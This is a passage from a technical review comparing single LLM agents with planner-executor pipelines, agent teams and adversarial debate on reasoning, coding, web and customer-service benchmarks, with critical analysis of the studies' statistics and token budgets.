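Qwen3-4B doubled its score because a far stronger model had already worked out how to solve the problem. This supports pairing a large planner with a small executor, but it isn't evidence that planning itself improves reasoning, since GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 1.1 points from its own plans.

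The third row is more relevant to when planning hurts. Qwen3.8-27B solved about 13 fewer problems with the older model's plans than with no plan. It also had the full problem description, so it could have ignored the plans, but it apparently followed many of them and produced worse solutions.

A good plan doesn't guarantee a correct program either. On one contest problem, Qwen3-8B planned to sort the numbers and count how often each would be the smallest or largest in a group, which avoids listing every group. The program it wrote from this plan was wrong. Ministral-3-8B, which had also failed on its own, wrote a correct program from the same plan.

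Recent work in maths has mostly moved planning into training, as *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) describes. *PLAN-TUNING* (2025) trained small models on plans from Gemini 2.0 Flash and reports better accuracy on maths benchmarks. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) rewarded a planner for how much its reasoning helped a fixed executor. When solving maths problems alone, this planner matched or beat one rewarded only for the executor's success, so the training seems to have improved its reasoning in general.

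*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trained a separate planner and executor as a baseline. It explains their failures by noting that a fixed plan depends on every step succeeding, so an early error carries through to the end. The paper's own method, in which the planner adapts as the executor works, gave more stable reasoning on long problems.

### One model against five teams

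These experiments leave open whether the model without a plan would have caught up if it had been allowed the same extra computation. Tran and Kiela (2026) addressed this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by fixing the number of thinking tokens. Their budget covers all intermediate reasoning in a workflow but excludes prompts and final answers. A single model gets the whole budget in one call, while a team has to divide it.

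The questions came from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue. A hop is one link in a chain of facts, so finding the birthplace of a film's director takes two hops. The published prompts contain the question but no source documents, so the models had to recall the facts.

The main opponent was plan-and-execute with several executors, which Tran and Kiela call Sequential. A planner breaks the question into ordered steps. Each worker carries out one step with an equal share of the budget, after reading the question, the whole plan and the earlier workers' outputs. An aggregator then gives the final answer. The other four teams were:

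- parallel subtasks, where a planner hands out independent pieces of the question;
- parallel roles, with two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic;
- debate, where two agents answer and criticise each other before a judge chooses;
- an ensemble, where a judge chooses among independent answers.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over both question sets and four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

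| Thinking tokens allowed | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Planner with sequential workers | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
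| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

From 1,000 tokens upwards, the single model leads the sequential team by 3 to 4 points. Its lead over debate, parallel roles and the ensemble shrinks to less than a point at 10,000 tokens, so they are effectively tied in accuracy, although the single model uses fewer tokens. The budget is a maximum, and with Qwen on MuSiQue the single model used about 1,460 of its 10,000 tokens, debate 4,470 and the ensemble 6,230.

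The next table gives the individual results at 1,000 tokens.

| Model | FRAMES: single | FRAMES: sequential | FRAMES: debate | MuSiQue: single | MuSiQue: sequential | MuSiQue: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 26.0 | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 44.8 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 33.1 | 28.7 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 44.4 |

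The single model beats the sequential team in all eight cases, though only by about a point with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen on MuSiQue is the cleanest comparison, because both sides used just over 900 tokens. Of the 1,175 questions, 96 were answered correctly by the single model alone and 60 by the team alone. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

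These counts are more useful than the published confidence intervals, which look too narrow. With 1,175 questions and an accuracy of 27%, sampling error alone gives an interval of about 2.5 points either side, but the paper reports 26.8% to 27.6%. One of its scores lies outside its own interval. Each model also graded its own answers, but it was given the correct answer, so self-grading probably affected all the designs similarly.

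Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. On MuSiQue it beat the single model at every budget, and by 3 to 5 points at budgets above 100 tokens, partly because the single model left some of its thinking budget unused. When Tran and Kiela asked the single model to weigh at least two interpretations of the question before answering, the gap shrank by more than half on average.

They also read Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning to see where the designs went wrong. The sequential team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single model. This sometimes helped the team correctly answer a question that the single model had explored too little, but more often the team drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single model was right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

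Stronger models may not need protection from this. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team.

### The exception at 100 tokens

With 100 thinking tokens, the sequential team led by 7.4 points. Tran and Kiela put little weight on this lead because neither design can reason usefully in so few tokens. Their appendix suggests a second reason, that Gemini did not keep to the limit.

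| Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, 100 tokens requested | Thinking tokens reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 84 | 36.8% |
| Planner with sequential workers | 281 | 65.4% |

Google describes the thinking budget as a guide, not a hard cap, so each of the several calls a team makes can overrun. The team's average lead was 12.7 points with the two Gemini models but only 2.1 with the two open-weight models, where the limit held. Even the smaller lead may partly reflect the outputs that the planner and workers write for each other, which don't count as thinking.

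Gemini's reported thinking-token counts are hard to trust. When Tran and Kiela requested a budget of 10,000 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the reported count for the single model was 1,687, but its visible thoughts came to roughly 359. When they requested 100 on FRAMES, the reported count for the sequential team was 73, but its visible thoughts came to roughly 753. They therefore compared designs by requested budget. That is reasonable when nothing better is available, but only the open-weight results come from budgets they could enforce.

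### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single model to win. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $C$ the single model's full context, meaning the question and all the reasoning so far. Let $M$ be a message that one agent writes from $C$ and passes to another. The mutual information between $Y$ and something a reader sees, $X$, is

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

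where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains after reading $X$.

The argument has three steps. Because the agent writes $M$ from $C$ alone, perhaps with some random sampling, a reader who already has $C$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $M$. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

The last step turns information into accuracy. Take the best possible rule for guessing the answer from the message. A reader of the full context can write the same message, apply the same rule and be right equally often, and may also have a better rule available. So the lowest achievable error rate $P_e$ satisfies

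$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

For example, suppose a question has four equally likely answers, and two clues in the context each rule out half of them. A reader with both clues is always right. If the message includes only one clue, the next agent, however capable, can be right at most half the time.

The theorem is correct, but it can't account for a lead of 3 or 4 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that when all agents receive the same prompt, an ideal reader does equally well with the prompt alone or with the prompt plus everything the agents wrote. In the tested team, every worker and the aggregator could still read the original question, so the theorem predicts a tie between ideal readers. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, it implies no ranking of real systems that use equal numbers of tokens.

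The same reasoning would also imply that thinking is useless, because a model's thoughts come from the question and can't contain more information about the answer than the question does. But the single model's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 41.8% when its thinking budget grew from 100 tokens to 1,000.

Thinking changes how much of the information a limited reader can use. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, but few people can see them at a glance, so writing "83 × 97" next to it helps. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a particular reader can compute. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for Shannon information. A good plan could help an executor in the same way.

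A team can also gain if one member adds information that the others lack. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes a critic that rechecks the existing records from a specialist that retrieves a missing one. Both can improve a decision, but only the specialist adds new information.

### When the single model loses track

Tran and Kiela also consider a model that effectively uses only a degraded version, $\tilde{C}$, of its context $C$. The theorem still guarantees that $C$ is at least as informative as the messages $M$, but it doesn't guarantee this for $\tilde{C}$. A team can therefore outperform the single model if its messages preserve more information than $\tilde{C}$ does.

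They tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue by corrupting the model's thoughts before it wrote an answer. In one version, they replaced a share of the thoughts with random tokens.

| Share of thoughts replaced | Single model | Planner with sequential workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The team moved ahead only under the heaviest corruption, when the researchers masked 70% of the thoughts, and its lead of about one point was within sampling error. It never led by a meaningful margin when they deleted words or inserted irrelevant sentences. The test also only loosely reflects the practical concern about long documents. The corruption affected the thinking but not the outputs that workers passed to one another, which may be why the team's accuracy barely changed.

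Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out how long a task must be before splitting it pays. In their model, a single agent's context grows with every step and each step becomes more likely to fail. Fresh agents avoid this growth, but every handoff risks losing something. If failure grows linearly with context, giving each step its own agent wins when the number of steps $L$ satisfies

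$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

Here $h$ is the loss per handoff, $s$ the length of the summary passed on, $k$ the number of tokens each step adds, and $\lambda$ the extra loss per token of context. Losses are negative logarithms of success probabilities, so they add up across steps. Anchan and Sen give the example of a ledger with 400 tokens per transaction, 300-token summaries, $h = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.000005$, which puts the threshold at 21.5 steps. The following success rates come from their illustrative figures.

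| Steps | One agent throughout | New agent for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |
| 100 | below 0.1% | 5% |

They then ran a real version of the ledger task with a 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, giving each agent five steps. They had measured context loss and handoff loss separately, and used those measurements to predict that splitting the task between agents would do better beyond about 10 steps. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 points of the prediction each time. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover at about 10 is untested.

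Length alone doesn't always impair reasoning. In a pilot with the same model, padding the prompt from about 100 tokens to 63,000 left arithmetic errors at around 6%. But at 63,000 tokens the model omitted the required answer line in 25.5% of responses, compared with none at the shortest length. A four-hop question with no documents resembles neither situation, so a single model's lead there is weak evidence about long tasks.

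Who writes the plan matters on long tasks too. Anchan and Sen cite an audit in which GPT-5 had to follow investors' transactions through long price tables. Dividing the work as a human expert had designed raised its score to 96.5, from 57.0 with self-consistency, while automated multi-agent frameworks added at most 6.6 points.

### Why planning might help code and hurt science questions

In Li and colleagues' tests, plan-and-execute gave their 7B model its largest gain on HumanEval and its largest loss on ARC-Challenge. No experiment described here tests the reason directly, but the other results suggest one. Suppose a share $q$ of plans is good, the executor is right with probability $a$ after a good plan and $b$ after a bad one, and the model alone is right with probability $a_0$. Planning helps when

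$$q > \frac{a_0 - b}{a - b}$$

To use invented but plausible numbers, a model might solve a coding task 50% of the time alone, 75% with a good plan and 30% with a bad one. Planning would then improve accuracy if at least 45% of the plans were good. On an easy science question, the figures might be 87%, 95% and 20%. At least 90% of the plans would then have to be good, because a good plan would raise accuracy by only 8 points, while a bad one would lower it by 67.

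Li and colleagues argue that code gives a planner more to do, and the larger gains on hard problems in Jiang and colleagues' study fit this account. Qwen3.8-27B's loss of accuracy with a weaker model's plans fits it too, since the model followed bad plans on a task it could often do alone. But most of the newer models that Wang, Sun and colleagues tested also lost accuracy with their own plans, so planning doesn't always help with code.

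On multiple-choice science questions, a plan may steer the executor towards one option. *Planner and Executor* (2025) guards against this by telling the executor to ignore any answer or option letter in the plan. The format can't be the whole problem, though, because PS+ raised accuracy by 6.7 points on CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple choice. In PS+, one model wrote both the plan and the answer in a single response and could revise its reasoning as it went. Li and colleagues' executor received a finished plan from another call, which may have made an early mistake harder to correct.

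## Agent teams on coding, planning and web tasks with tools

Most of the benchmarks so far give a model a question and grade its answer. Many practical tasks instead require an agent to search the web, edit a file or run a program, then read the result and decide what to do next. The agent acts through tools, which are functions the model can call. In the largest comparison on such tasks, teams did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, much worse at step-by-step planning, and about the same on most other tasks. The comparison also produced a rule for predicting when teams help, but the rule has held up only in part.

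### Five ways to organise the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and the current version adds two coding benchmarks for a total of 260. A configuration is one model in one layout on one benchmark. The layouts are:

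- Single agent: one agent works for up to ten steps and can see everything it has done so far.
- Independent: three agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their results. This resembles sampling for a majority vote, but the final step writes a synthesis.
- Centralised: an orchestrator gives work to three agents, reviews what they return and can assign more, for up to five rounds. This is plan-and-execute with the repeated checking of reflection.
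- Decentralised: three agents exchange findings for three rounds and settle on an answer, as in peer debate.
- Hybrid: a centralised team whose workers can also exchange some messages directly.

No agent was told to oppose another, so the study doesn't cover adversarial debate. The main experiments used three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). Every layout had the same tools and task instructions.

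Kim and colleagues also say the layouts were matched for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but the match looks loose. A single agent could take 10 steps, while a decentralised team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps per round). Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also note that Kim and colleagues describe no token limit enforced during a run. The comparison therefore probably favours the teams.

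### Results by task

The table shows average success rates over nine models, in per cent, with the relative change from the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, analyst questions (50) | 34.9 | Centralised, 63.1 (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55 (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research (100) | 31.8 | Decentralised, 34.7 (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21 (−35%) |
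| Workbench, office tasks (100) | 62.9 | Decentralised, 66.4 (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56 (−11%) |
| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft (100) | 56.8 | Hybrid, 34.6 (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0 (−70.0%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs (20) | 52.2 | Hybrid, 51.1 (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4 (−14.9%) |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks (20) | 34.4 | Independent, 35.0 (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8 (−19.2%) |

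Only Finance Agent and PlanCraft show large effects for every team. The 9.2% relative gain on web research is 2.9 percentage points, or about 26 more successes in 900 attempts. Out of 180 attempts, the best team solved two fewer problems than the single agent on SWE-bench Verified and one more on Terminal-Bench.

Kim and colleagues explain the two large effects by whether the work can be divided. In Finance Agent, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In PlanCraft, every crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, so a plan based on an old inventory is out of date. The explanation fits, but it depends heavily on these two benchmarks. Their task complexity score doesn't capture the difference, because it is nearly the same for Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419). The score is also partly circular, since one of its three components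 is the observed harm from coordination.

Most of the gain in finance didn't require agents to communicate. Independent agents scored about 20 points higher than a single agent, and adding an orchestrator raised the score by roughly another 8. Synthesizing three independent attempts therefore accounts for about 70% of the total gain. This resembles the finding on static benchmarks that voting captures most or all of the benefit of debate.

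### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations to predict the success rate from the model, the task and the layout. Two of its terms produce their best-known rule, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time:

$$0.040\,a - 0.236\,P\,a$$

Here $a$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and $P$ is the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents raises the predicted score as long as $P$ is below $0.040/0.236 = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

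The estimate of the threshold is very imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were known exactly, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, a range of more than ten percentage points.

The second coefficient, which represents falling returns, has a p-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis and 0.105 once the analysis accounts for results on the same benchmark being related. Kim and colleagues still call falling returns their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's success rate by itself stays significant. But that coefficient is positive and shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well.

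They also tested the rule directly on the two coding benchmarks, where it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. Each case had only 20 tasks, so a typical score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. Picking the best of four teams also makes a gain likely by chance alone, but averaging their scores removes that advantage. The published table lists nine models on each benchmark, or 18 cases. In the nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, the best team always beat it, but the team average did so only six times. In the eight where the single agent scored above 45%, the team average was always lower. The evidence is therefore stronger for avoiding a team when the single agent is strong than for using one when it is weak.

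Even the losses could be partly an artefact, as Yang and Shi explain. The gain from a team is its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent is lucky, its score is too high and the gain is too low by the same amount, so strong single agents will seem to leave less room for teams even if they don't. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the variation in single-agent scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. If the true slope between ability and gain is $\beta$, a simple regression tends towards

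$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

With no true relationship and 20% noise, the regression would still show a slope of −0.2, so the gain would seem to shrink by 2 points for every 10 points of single-agent success. The same problem may affect Kim and colleagues' regression, because for single agents the outcome and the predictor $P$ come from the same runs.

### A test on customer service

Yang and Shi tested the rule on τ²-bench, in which an agent must help a simulated customer while following a company's written policy. Their agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that used the tools and a policy adviser. The team could use up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation. Yang and Shi preregistered their plan and ran about 7,950 conversations in the airline, retail and telecom domains.

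The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the basic checks, and tied in the remaining one. The table shows the three combinations in which the single agent scored below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain. The "planning single agent" is one agent that plans and reviews each step itself and has the same token limit as the team.

| Model and domain | Single agent | Team | Team without a token limit | Planning single agent |
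|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7 | 19.3 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 45.3 |

The team did clearly worse than the single agent in both telecom cases. Without the token limit, the Gemini team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. Across all 13 combinations, about three-quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens.

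The team's design explains part of the result. Its orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the tools it was asking the database agent to use, and only 25% of its orders to change a record were carried out exactly as written. A fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the experiment with it. The planning single agent could see the definitions, so its lead over the team can't be attributed solely to the team's division of work. The rule also concerns the best of four layouts, so one centralised team's poor performance doesn't refute it.

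It is unclear whether the gain falls as models improve. Yang and Shi avoided the artefact in the formula above by measuring each model's ability on the other two domains. They estimated a slope of −0.41 (95% confidence interval −1.51 to 0.68), which is compatible with a steep decline or none. The gain also depends on which model plays the simulated customer. With a different one, the GPT-5-nano airline team led by 10 points.

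### Overhead when there are many tools

Kim and colleagues also found that using a team hurts performance more on tasks with many tools. The proposed explanation, which is plausible, is that agents sharing a token budget have less left for choosing tools and reading their output after reading one another's messages. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, decentralised teams 26.1 and hybrid teams 44.3.

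The results by task don't fit the pattern, though. On Workbench, which has 16 tools, the decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench, which has two tools, the centralised team's success rate was almost a fifth lower than the single agent's.

The regression also gives little support to the proposed pattern. Kim and colleagues measure efficiency as success divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent, which gives 0.466 for single agents and 0.074 for hybrid teams. The coefficient for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools is −0.096, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.154 to −0.037. Taken alone, a negative coefficient means efficient layouts lose some of their advantage as tools are added, the opposite of the proposed pattern. The coefficient's p-value also rises from 0.002 to 0.205 after allowing for related results on the same benchmark.

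A more serious problem is that each layout has a single fixed value for each of five measures (efficiency, overhead, message density, repeated work and error amplification), whatever the model or task. Five layouts are too few to separate the effects of these measures and the number of agents. If hybrid teams do badly, the regression can't show whether the cause is their overhead, their low efficiency or their size.

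### What error amplification measures

The third pattern concerns mistakes that spread through a team. Kim and colleagues define error amplification for whole tasks as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

$$A_e = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

A value above 1 means the team fails more often. They also report a second version based on the tokens in execution traces, the logs of what each agent wrote and did. The well-known figures come from this second version: 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of the first version, describes the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

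The published success rates imply that independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams about 1.01 times as often. The 17-fold figure can't be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of 1.87. Kim and colleagues also report that the three communicating layouts made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more. A layout can therefore "amplify" errors 4.4-fold on one measure and reduce them on another.

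The regression shows no clear effect of amplification on success (coefficient 0.014, 95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.074, p = 0.658). The interaction between amplification and the number of tools is also indistinguishable from zero. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate is −0.080, with an interval from −0.148 to −0.012, which is significant by itself but not after correcting for the 19 coefficients tested.

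The ranking of the layouts is more believable than the exact numbers. An orchestrator can compare its workers' results and notice when one contradicts another. Centralised teams had logical contradictions in 9.1% of cases, compared with 16.8% for independent ones. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with deliberately faulty agents, in which teams with a supervisor held up better than groups of equal peers.

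The same paper explains why dividing a task doesn't protect against mistakes the way voting does. Three independent agents that are each right 90% of the time reach about 97% with a majority vote. If each agent instead handles a different part of a task and every part must be right, the team succeeds only 73% of the time.

### How well the model predicts

The regression's cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting. Kim and colleagues' first version reported 0.513 on four benchmarks. A simpler regression, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. The coordination measures and interactions therefore add 0.013 to $R^2$, with 16 more parameters. By the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, the full regression is the worst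 of the four that Kim and colleagues compare, although they describe it as the best.

Yet they report that it picks the best layout for 87% of held-out configurations, against 54% for a model based on ability alone and 20% for random choice. Both results can be true, because choosing a layout only requires ranking the options correctly. If the model predicts 60% for one layout and 50% for another, it chooses correctly even when the true rates are 40% and 30%. But the held-out configurations came from benchmarks that the model had already seen, so the 87% is weak evidence of how well it would choose for a new kind of task.

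A test on newer models was less successful. Kim and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus to test three models from late 2025 that were not included in the regression.

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 40 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 36 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

The regression predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, at 56%, but it was not the best for any of them. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored 6 points lower than a single agent.

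The 45% rule fit these results better. With both Gemini models, every kind of team outscored a single agent, by up to 14 points. GPT-5.2, which scores right at the threshold alone, gained at most 3 points from a team. On the coding benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Flash alone succeeded 80% and 60% of the time, no team beat it. Newer models can still benefit from teams on tasks they often fail, but three models on one web benchmark are thin evidence for a general rule.

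### Larger and simpler alternatives

Teams in the main experiments had three or four agents. When Kim and colleagues tried up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. They found that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, and their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten.

This limit may depend on how agents share their work. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents post messages to a shared store and cite the useful ones, without an orchestrator to assign jobs. The system kept improving up to 128 agents, and the paper attributes the diminishing returns of other teams to agents reading an unlimited amount of one another's output. A comparison system that sent everything through one coordinator lost more than half its score at a dropout rate of 0.2. *ExComm* (2026) reports that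 agents that communicate while they explore do better than independent ones, with both four and eight agents.

In Kim and colleagues' trials, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher. Within each company's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers by 2 to 5 points. The workers seem to matter at least as much as the planner on web research, unlike in the coding experiments, where a strong model's plan doubled a small model's score.

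Several other studies favour simpler systems. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that coding agents with good search and editing tools can rival elaborate teams of specialists. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turns the specialists' roles into skills for a single agent, which performs nearly as well as the team with far fewer tokens until it has too many similar skills to choose between. *Rethinking Scale* (2026) finds that, with small models, a single agent with tools offers the best balance of accuracy and energy use, because agents in teams often failed to hand over work or never tried to.

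## Adversarial debate: why assigned disagreement lowers accuracy

Adversarial debate assigns one agent to disagree, a role that none of the teams in the previous section had. In most tests, this setup is less accurate than the same model answering alone. The main reason is that the opponent has to argue against right answers as well as wrong ones, and the judge often can't tell whether the disputed answer is right. The loss in accuracy varies widely between studies, and two report gains.

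### The original design

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* to address a problem with reflection. Once a model is confident in an answer, they argued, it stops producing new ideas when asked to reconsider, even if the answer is wrong. They called this "degeneration of thought". In their design, a second agent argues against the first, the two exchange rebuttals, and a judge monitors the debate and can end it early.

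The design improved results on translating sentences that take common sense to interpret and on arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, someone who walks up a hill at 2 km/h and back down at 6 km/h averages 3 km/h, but most people first guess 4. An opponent is most useful on problems like these because the first answer is wrong more often than usual.

Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the agents had to disagree, and a moderate level worked best. In *Should We Be Going MAD?*, a comparison of debate methods that focused on medical questions, Smit, Duckworth and colleagues (2024) specified in the prompt how often an agent should agree with the others. When they told the agents to agree more, Liang and colleagues' design became much more accurate and could beat every non-debate method in the comparison. This result casts doubt on the original idea of making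 agents oppose each other, because an agent that agrees most of the time is closer to a second reader than to an opponent.

### Results on standard benchmarks

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* that Liang and colleagues compared their design with step-by-step prompting only on their own arithmetic set. The paper reports a broader test of five debate methods on four models and nine benchmarks, for 36 comparisons per method. Every method made about six calls per question, and the baseline was one step-by-step answer. Whether a difference counted as a win, a loss or a tie depended on three repeated runs. The counts below come from the published percentages.

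| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer debate, Du and colleagues' design | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| AgentVerse | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| ChatEval | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 2 | 13 | 21 |
| Adversarial debate, Liang and colleagues' design | 0 | 8 | 28 |

The published chart shows only two shares for adversarial debate, 22.2% and 77.8%. These must be ties and losses respectively, because the text reports no significant improvement for this design in any comparison. Adversarial debate lost all eight comparisons in maths, seven of eight in coding and 13 of 20 in general knowledge.

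The significance test accounts for variation between runs but not the choice of questions, so some of these losses could be small. With GPT-4o-mini, most losses were large. Across the nine benchmarks, the model averaged 77.0% with step-by-step prompting and 67.5% with adversarial debate. A plain prompt that didn't ask for reasoning averaged 71.4%. The worst result was on MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy fell from 72.9% to 51.9%.

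*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran the same design with GPT-4o-mini and found a much smaller loss on MATH, from 77.6% with step-by-step prompting to 76.0% with adversarial debate. It used a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 and checked the answers with a model trained for grading. Assigned disagreement alone can't explain both a 21-point loss and a 1.6-point loss, so settings or grading probably explain much of the larger one.

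*M3MAD-Bench* also compares adversarial and peer debate directly. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over seven text benchmarks, with up to 500 questions from each. The paper gives an average of 60.1 for GPT-4o-mini's adversarial debates, but the seven scores average 61.1.

| Model | Single call | Vote over five samples | Peer debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
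| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 61.1 |

Adversarial debate scored lower than a single call with every model, and 3 to 16 points lower than peer debate. The paper suggests that weak models lose the most accuracy because conflicting arguments derail their reasoning more easily. Small models had the two largest losses, but InternLM3-8B is about the same size and lost only 3 points, and GPT-4o-mini lost more than the weaker Qwen2.5-14B.

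The effect of debate on maths accuracy depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75.0% to 40.6% on MATH and from 53.6% to 24.2% on GSM-Hard, while InternLM3-8B gained 2.0 and 3.6 points on the same tests. Perhaps some models handle the debate format badly for reasons unrelated to how well they reason.

The ranking was similar on six benchmarks with images. Adversarial debate scored below peer debate with all five models tested, but it beat a single call with two of them, by 2.4 points with LLaVA-Next-7B and 0.4 with InternVL3-14B.

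### What the opponent has to do

The problem starts with the prompts that Li and colleagues used with their 7B model. One call first answers the question step by step. The affirmative agent receives this answer after the words "You think the correct answer is" and has to restate it with reasons. The negative agent then reads this case, and its prompt requires it to disagree even if the case is right.

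The other instructions are milder. The general prompt tells both debaters that they needn't fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer. In later turns, the prompt asks each agent whether it agrees with the other, so the negative agent could withdraw its objection. But the judge evaluates both sides at the end of each round, after reading the case the negative agent was required to make against the first answer.

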